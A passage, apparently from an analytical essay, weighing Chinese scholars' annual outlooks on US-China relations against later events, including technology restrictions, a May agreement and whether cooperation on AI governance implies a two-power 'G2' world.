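Xiao's description of the Biden years in the 2025 edition fits this sequence well: the two governments reduced the risk of open conflict while the technology restrictions grew. The published outlook from the 2026 edition is harder to test, because almost any year would confirm its prediction of disruptions of varying severity in different regions. Yang reports no forecast about chips or talks on AI. The May agreement makes it harder to claim that multipolarity has already arrived. Sun denies that cooperation on AI would create a "G2", a world run by two powers, but also writes that no framework for governing technology can be effective without both China and the United States. In AI, at least, these two countries still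 matter far more than the other poles.
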